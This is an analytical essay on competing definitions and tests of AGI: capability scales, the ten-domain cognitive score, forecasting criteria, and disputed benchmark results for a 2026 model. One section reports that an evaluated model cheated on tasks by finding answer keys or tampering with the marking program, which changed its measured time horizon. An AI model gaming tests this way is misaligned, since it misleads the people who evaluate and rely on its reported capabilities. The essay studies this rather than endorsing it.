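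The historical claim is too strong. A printing press outperformed monks at copying but could do nothing else, and no single machine has ever done most of the paid work of its time. Togelius is right that the second repair makes the definition untestable, but the first works better than he allows. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise as habits change, and this causes little confusion because they publish what is in the basket. Similarly, others can test a claim that a system can do 90% of the desk work of January 2025, and the result will stand whatever jobs people invent afterwards.

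The result wouldn't show whether the system could do the jobs of 2035. For that we would want to know how well it learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what its makers built into it, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, quotes his shorter definition of AGI: "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".

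Chollet argues that developers can train a system to be skilled at any fixed task if they have enough data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. If two invoice agents each get 195 bills right, but one studied a million settled invoices and the other studied fifty, Chollet would rate the second as more intelligent. Chen and colleagues would rate them equally, because they don't penalise slow learning. Their view suits a company that only wants its invoices paid, but a company that expects to give the agent a different job next year should prefer the fast learner.

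A tester can't apply Chollet's definition without knowing what a system was trained on, and developers often don't disclose that. One way round this is to use puzzles unlike anything in the training data, as the ARC-AGI tests do. However, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newest of these tests with one harness and 99.9% with another.

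### How well, and compared with whom

"Levels of AGI", the framework by Morris and colleagues, has the most detailed scale of skill. It rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system does one task or a clearly limited set, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below in September 2023.

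| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
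| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues thought the chatbots of 2023 were "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" (level 1) at most other tasks, so they placed them at that level overall. They judge capabilities, so a system's inner workings don't affect its level. But they allow that advances in interpretability might one day produce measures of process that belong in a definition.

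The scale is harder than it looks because it compares systems with "skilled adults", meaning only people who have the skill a task requires. The comparison group for written English is fluent, literate adults, and for bookkeeping it is bookkeepers. A system at the 50th percentile is as good as an average practitioner. A "Competent AGI" would have to be as good as the average practitioner of most trades that don't need a body, and no human comes close to that. Morris and colleagues nevertheless regard this level as the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI. They put OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

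"Levels of AGI" does not specify what share of tasks is enough. It suggests that the figure is very high but below 100%, because people are also uneven and we still call them generally intelligent. Since, in its view, nobody can list all the tasks a sufficiently general system could do, it proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system passes most of the benchmark, including the new additions, its remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter in practice.

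This is a reasonable way to gather evidence, but it leaves much to judgment. Suppose a system passes 97% of the tasks, and the 3% it fails include every task that involves remembering last week. A tester who counts tasks will pass it, but one who looks for things that people can typically do and the system can't will fail it. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people it is compared with may use tools, including AI tools. If they may, the standard rises every time somebody releases a better tool.

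### How much human help

Morris and colleagues rate independence on a separate scale, because a capable system need not work alone. Their six levels of autonomy describe how a person and an AI system divide the work. The last column gives the kind of general system they thought would probably make each arrangement workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | General system likely to be needed |
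|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Revising text with a grammar checker | None |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks for it | Summarising a set of documents | Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Competent AGI |
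| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the work | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works entirely on its own | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

People may also choose a lower level of autonomy than a system could manage. A driving school would want a car without automation even if perfect self-driving cars existed. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous system acts as people want and knows when to consult them, so Level 5 requires more than the absence of a supervisor. The invoice agent's standing instruction to ask about large bills is a crude substitute for knowing when to consult people.

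In 2023 the paper by Morris and colleagues marked autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Three years later, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra can fill out forms, update records, build a website and troubleshoot software, largely on its own once it has a goal. Morris and colleagues thought such independence would require a system to outperform roughly 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, and few people would rank Astra that high. Companies evidently hand work over to AI sooner than they should according to the paper's table.

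Under OpenAI's charter, by contrast, a system must be "highly autonomous" to be an AGI. Business Standard splits the charter's definition into breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra comes closer to meeting the autonomy requirement than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps, it scored 41.4%. Neither score shows whether Astra could do "most" of the work people are paid for, because neither measures a share of the world's work. But if more than half of its workflows fail, a business that uses Astra has to check every one, and so still has to do much of the supervision.

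Analysts disagree about Astra partly because they allow for different amounts of help. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Forrester, a research firm, classifies Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester's analysts admit that the learning lasts only for a session and that the collaboration is unreliable, and they assume that systems in this category are closely supervised. A system that needs close supervision can't satisfy the charter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has nevertheless suggested that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI. The AGI Society thinks the published evidence doesn't support the claim.

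A definition should also distinguish between kinds of help. Somebody may write detailed instructions beforehand, correct mistakes along the way, or check the result at the end. If thirty of the agent's 195 correct bills were correct only because the finance manager quietly fixed them, the score would measure the combined performance of the agent and the manager.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel separate independence from other features in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) by describing agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without outside direction, and generality is the range of tasks and roles it can handle. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, and goal complexity is how far its goals require it to plan and break problems into parts. The invoice agent has a fair amount of autonomy and considerable efficacy, because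 it can move money, but little generality. The all-knowing oracle that Chen and colleagues imagine has great generality but hardly any efficacy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't combine the four dimensions into a score or set a level at which an agent becomes an AGI. This is an advantage for governance, because each dimension can call for a different precaution, but it leaves open whether AGI has arrived. Others, such as Anthony Aguirre, have also based proposals for regulation on autonomy and generality.

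### A cognitive definition with a behavioural test

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total score and is assessed with tasks adapted from tests for people. A score of 100% means AGI. The table shows each model's points out of ten.

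| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model from the summer of 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard to track the industry's progress against the definition. Even in 2025 the score depended on the choice of model. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements, while Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last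 Bottlenecks*, reported that Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often.

The standard of skill is lower than in "Levels of AGI" in one way, because the comparison is with a single person rather than the practitioners of every trade. But Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the tests, which is more than a university degree guarantees. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, since the tasks range from calculus to deciding which of two notes is higher.

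Like Burnell and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues divide the mind into faculties but test what a system does, so their definition is both cognitive and behavioural. The tests don't isolate the faculties cleanly. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott describe a visual reasoning test on which leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Poor visual perception can therefore lower a model's reasoning score. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities depend on one another and that many of the tests measure several at once.

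The definition is most clearly cognitive in its treatment of workarounds. A model can compensate for missing long-term memory by keeping a very long record of the conversation in view, or for unreliable recall by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. The invoice agent's file of notes on past suppliers looks like another example, and it wouldn't count as long-term memory under this definition.

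Hendrycks and colleagues object to relying on a long record because it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a behavioural test that lasts several weeks will expose the weakness, so nobody needs to exclude notes in advance. If an agent with good notes passes such a test, a zero for memory describes its design rather than its abilities. It's also unclear which aids count as contortions. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that sometimes writes out its reasoning before answering, and this too uses a strength in writing to support a weaker faculty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

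Hendrycks and colleagues also used some discretion in choosing domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in its version of the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain and no ability to move would get 50% on that score, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't deduct anything for its inability to move.

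Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart would see value judgements in both scores. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they examined many definitions of AGI and argued that the people who write them present social and political choices as technical ones. They want wider and more democratic participation in deciding what machine intelligence should be. The sample questions for the ten domains give their argument some support. One is about the president of the United States and another is about the American civil rights movement, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A definition based on paid work reflects a different choice, because it gives no weight to raising one's own children.

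Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that no purely technical argument can determine which tasks belong on the list. The No Free Lunch theorem implies this, since some tasks have to count for more than others. Choosing the tasks involves a value judgment, but the results aren't a matter of opinion, because supporters and opponents of a published list can run the same tests and agree on what the system did. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' criticism is strongest when someone announces that a machine has "human-level intelligence" without saying which human abilities were on the list, because people who would have chosen differently then have no list to dispute.

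### Uneven ability

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Researchers call such a profile "jagged", and whether a system with this profile counts as AGI depends on how one combines the scores.

An invented system that scores 100 in nine of the ten domains and 0 in the tenth has a mean score of 90 and a minimum of 0. A second invented system, which scores 90 in every domain, has the same mean but a minimum of 90. If we treat the domains as the tasks, the first system is an AGI under a definition that requires competence at most tasks, but not under one that requires competence at all of them. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

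The mean can also be a misleading guide to how much useful work a system can do, because most jobs need several abilities together. Suppose every job needs three of the ten domains and all combinations are equally common. The first system can't do any job that needs its missing domain, so it can do 70% of them. If every job needs five domains, the figure falls to 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same warning about their own score, noting that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

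Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean towards the minimum:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

The letters s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> stand for the scores in the n domains, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Starting from a total one point higher than the current one, Fourati calculated 58 for GPT-5 with the ordinary mean, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. The 16 is an artefact of replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which Fourati did because a geometric mean that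 includes a zero is zero.

To get one figure, he averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He supports the formula by noting that these figures are close to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests. But he uses a different test for each model, and two near matches are weak evidence for a formula.

His method does show how much a single weakness can matter. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its ordinary mean would rise from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54. How much progress this represents depends on the user's tasks. The small change is right for someone whose tasks rarely need lasting memory, and the large one for someone whose tasks nearly always do.

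The choice of average matters less as the pass mark rises. With ten equally weighted domains, a system can reach a mean of 90 with a zero in one of them, but a mean of 95 requires at least 50 in every domain, and a mean of 100 requires 100 in every domain. Fourati's criticism therefore applies to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues use to track progress, but not to their definition of AGI, which a system with any weakness can't meet. It hardly applies to Khoja's forecast either, which gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

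Toner uses uneven ability to explain why people now disagree so much about whether AGI exists. If AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, systems would have met all the common definitions at about the same time, and their differences in wording would hardly have mattered. If a system scored equally in every domain, its mean and minimum scores would be equal, so supporters of the "most tasks" and "all tasks" definitions would announce AGI at nearly the same time. Real systems have uneven scores, so the announcements could come years apart. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was a decade or more away.

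Toner compares AGI to a cloud that looked like a single point from a distance. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so the term no longer indicates a direction. She and Togelius both conclude that people should stop using it and instead name the particular ability they mean. Toner's suggestions include AI that fully automates AI research and AI that is as adaptable as humans.

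Her milestones are clearer than "AGI", but anyone using them still has to settle the three points. "Fully automated AI research" specifies the field of work and rules out human help. It doesn't specify how good the research must be, so a system that ran a laboratory by itself but produced only mediocre papers would qualify on some readings but not others.

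## How forecasters and testers decide whether a system qualifies

Anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive needs to know what would prove the prediction right. Forecasting questions therefore come with resolution criteria, which are written conditions for settling them, and usually with a rule about who decides if people disagree.

### Turning a definition into a question

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast world events. Nearly 2,000 volunteers have predicted when AGI will arrive, under two sets of criteria.

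The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about the easier set. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four things that a single system must be able to do, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for convincing chatbots.
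2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

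The system must also be unified, so four specialist programs joined together would not qualify. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example.

The harder question asks about the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its wording, and the forecasting site Manifold has a copy with all four criteria, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Here it is enough that at least some humans can do each task:

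1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to unmask the machine.
2. Control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions.
3. Average at least 90% across the subjects in a well-known question-and-answer dataset.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the first answer to each.

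The third criterion used to be stricter. Manifold still has the older wording, which also requires at least 75% in every subject. A one-line edit removed that minimum and left only the average. The dataset covers 57 subjects, so under the newer wording a system could score zero in five of them if it got full marks in the rest. The choice between an average and a minimum also matters a great deal for the ten-domain score.

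A public demonstration settles either question, as does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official date of AGI's arrival is the day somebody first publicly described the system, even if the verdict comes much later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI by job performance. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute uses people's performance in 2025 as the standard, which is close to the frozen list of tasks that Togelius considered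 and rejected.

Nobody has to run those tests in thousands of occupations, because the institute asks its standing panel of experts, called LEAP, when most panelists will agree that such a system exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises asking panelists what panelists will say. One commenter replied that researchers often ask people about others' opinions because it encourages honest answers. A vote at least produces a verdict without a list of tests. The drawback is that a panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, but that her colleagues will take ten years to admit it, should answer 2045.

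AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Because the survey collects opinions, it needs no procedure for deciding who was right.

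The median in the table is the date by which respondents, taken together, see an even chance of the event.

| Question | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | About 1,800 users of Metaculus | September 2027 |
| "First general AI system" | About 1,900 users of Metaculus | November 2030 |
| Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Experts on the panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
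| The same | Superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of every occupation | AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | 2116 |

The two Metaculus medians have moved a long way in a short time. In July 2026 they stood at August 2028 and October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes it seem closer than the full forecast implies. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. If it does, the chance that it will do so by 2050 is 50%, rising to 75% by 2065. Someone who held all these views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

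### Why the dates differ

The medians range from 2027 to 2116, partly because the definitions differ. The two Metaculus questions give a rough idea of how much this matters, since similar groups of people answered both and the dates are about three years apart. Most of that three-year gap presumably comes from the model car and the harder Turing test.

Another comparison of Metaculus forecasts also suggests that the robotics requirement delays the expected date for general AI. The site's users expect the first superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the first general AI system. This calculation is unreliable, since far fewer people answered the superintelligence question and medians don't strictly add up. But the order makes sense if software advances faster than robotics. A system could be better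 than every scientist at science and still not qualify as general because no robot hand could assemble the toy Ferrari in the test.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers the four criteria too strict because they require robotics, and too loose because a system could meet them without being able to complete a long project. Both objections seem right. An agent that met all four might still be unable to keep track of a company's invoices for more than a week or so.

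The survey of AI researchers shows that wording alone can change forecasts by decades. The researchers gave dates 69 years apart for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and when they could do every occupation. The two dates should be close together, because any occupation is a bundle of tasks. No difference in definition or theory of how AI will develop explains the gap. People seem to answer differently when they think of a whole job, perhaps because they picture a particular person doing it. This is a reason to put little weight on any single date from such a survey.

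Forecasts also shift because forecasters' beliefs change, and this is clearest where the definition stays fixed. The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in a smaller survey the year before. On Metaculus, according to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for the first general AI system was 50 years away in 2020. By October 2025 it was June 2033. It then hardly moved for several months and is now November 2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared well-known forecasters under one shared definition and found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, then moved them later, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

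Forecasts also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours notes that superforecasters gave later dates than the Metaculus crowd using the same definition. But on the jobs definition, the forecasts of superforecasters and experts are only three years apart.

The largest remaining gap in the table that matters is the twenty years between the Metaculus crowd and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The institute's question doesn't require a robot, which should make its date earlier, but it does require top professional performance in every desk occupation, which is far more than Metaculus's four tests. The experts may also expect slower progress than the Metaculus forecasters do. The only way to tell which explains the gap would be to ask the same people both questions.

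The forecast date for weakly general AI slipped from October 2027 to August 2028 between October 2025 and July 2026, even though models were improving quickly, and then moved earlier again. Perhaps forecasters doubted that anyone would run a Loebner-style contest or teach a chatbot a 1984 video game under the required conditions. The crowd now places a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, so some forecasters evidently think an existing system will qualify once someone tests it.

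### One model, two scores

Testers have to decide what they are testing before they can score it. For example, one organisation gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, two very different scores on the same day.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it records both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player takes. For comparison, it recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games.

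ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The costs are for the whole test and are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
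| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps between requests only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI built for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

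The two figures in the headlines, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The scores with the two harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at the "high" setting. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the other, apparently because a model has to think hard when it must reconstruct its understanding from notes every time, rather than remember it. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times faster and used half as much text.

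ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI reports 99.9% on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Under a behavioural definition, which judges the whole system, OpenAI has the better case for using its score, because the adapter lets Astra remember its reasoning from one move to the next, as every human player did. But a buyer who runs Astra through another company's software, with only written notes to carry the work forward, should expect a result closer to the lower Standard score.

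Tools make the question even harder. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For one maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against the game. ARC Prize warns against comparing these results with the human ones, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

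The most impressive result is Astra's efficiency. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because it supposed that an AI would need much more trial and error. If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet holds, this is better evidence of it than any exam result. But the evidence covers only one kind of task, since every game has fixed rules and a definite end, unlike office work.

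### When the model cheats

Even with the system settled, the scoring rule can change the result by more than the choice of harness did. METR measures an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, P(t) is the AI's chance of completing it, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task that the AI completes half the time, because the fraction is one half when t equals h.

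For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra, METR obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats if it gets the score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the program that marks its work. The horizon is shorter if testers count such runs as failures than if they count them as successes.

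The horizon can move so far because few tasks are very long, so the testers have to extend the curve beyond most of their data. Suppose β is 0.5 and a model completes 60% of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. The formula gives a horizon of 36 hours. If the testers reclassify a few runs and the success rate rises to 70%, the horizon becomes 87 hours. METR regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so we can conclude little more from either result than that the model is good at the longest tasks METR has.

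No scoring rule is simply correct here, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's capability, while counting it as success may overstate it. METR set out to measure capability, but its result came to depend on the model's propensity to cheat. An employer has an easier choice, because if the invoice agent makes up an order number to balance the books, the work hasn't been done, even if the agent could have done it honestly.

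### Testing machines on paid work

The definitions in OpenAI's charter and the Forecasting Research Institute's question both concern jobs, so the most direct test would be to give an AI a job. Two attempts at such a test in the autumn of 2025 produced very different results.

OpenAI's GDPval tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same field compared the AI's product with a human's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Assessors judged whether a reasonable client would accept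 the AI's work, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

These figures describe the models of 2025, so they are not a sound basis for judging Astra. The gap between the figures is still instructive because it comes from the design of the tests. GDPval's tasks came with the relevant documents and a clear description of what to produce. The freelance projects were longer, often required several kinds of file that had to fit together, and left the agent to notice its own mistakes. Within weeks, someone asking whether AI could do "most economically valuable work" could have found a respectable test to support either "about half" or "hardly any".

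For Astra, the nearest published equivalents are tests of work at a computer. Besides the scores on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench, OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests tasks an agent carries out by typing commands. These scores can't be converted into a share of occupations, let alone show that Astra meets the Forecasting Research Institute's requirement of "every occupation". The institute's limit on cost also matters in practice and would need a separate measurement. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 in total.

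### September 2026

OpenAI's Greg Brockman ended the briefing on Astra by welcoming his audience to the AGI era. According to the business newsletter The Hornet, he also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold. Asked about Astra in an interview, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the release.

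AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Under the Metaculus rules, a credible statement from a developer could have settled the date of AGI, and a company president is a highly authoritative source. But the statement has to say that the system meets the criteria, and Brockman did not address those involving racing cars or *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the questions stayed open.

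Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also criticises Marcus for appealing to a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage instead of the ten-domain definition he had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write. In Forrester's view, several of those tasks would require something closer to superintelligence.

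The charge of moving the goalposts is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude it. But the tasks do set a higher standard than the definition he had endorsed, and anyone who holds two definitions can always apply the harder one. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus as saying that to his knowledge no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He was writing about earlier models and wanted to see Astra attempt them.

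The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, responded by comparing Astra's results with the many tests proposed over the years. These include Turing's game, the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which it must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Nilsson Employment Test assesses whether a machine could do ordinary jobs. Marcus and Brundage's list has ten tasks, and success at eight counts as strong evidence of generality.

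Much of the comparison has no data or relies on second-hand results. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game, and nobody has evaluated Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims about AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more powerful internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. If one system does the mathematics and another fills in forms, neither has shown the breadth of the two together, although a company that sold them in a single harness might reasonably ask for them to count as one.

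ARC Prize, which had the strongest test result, called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." This was consistent with what it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of what people can do. He thinks there may never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general."

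A large enough set of tests could still show whether a system meets a stated definition, even if Walsh is right about a single test. The harder problem is that passing a test is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on the trouble with comparing AI systems and people: "We're building alien beings." Astra's skill at unfamiliar games is therefore weak evidence that it could run a small office for a week.

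Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes the first language models as general, though barely articulate. On the performance scale of Morris and colleagues, such systems are "Emerging AGI", so Agüera y Arcas and the sceptics disagree mainly about how much skill the term "AGI" implies.

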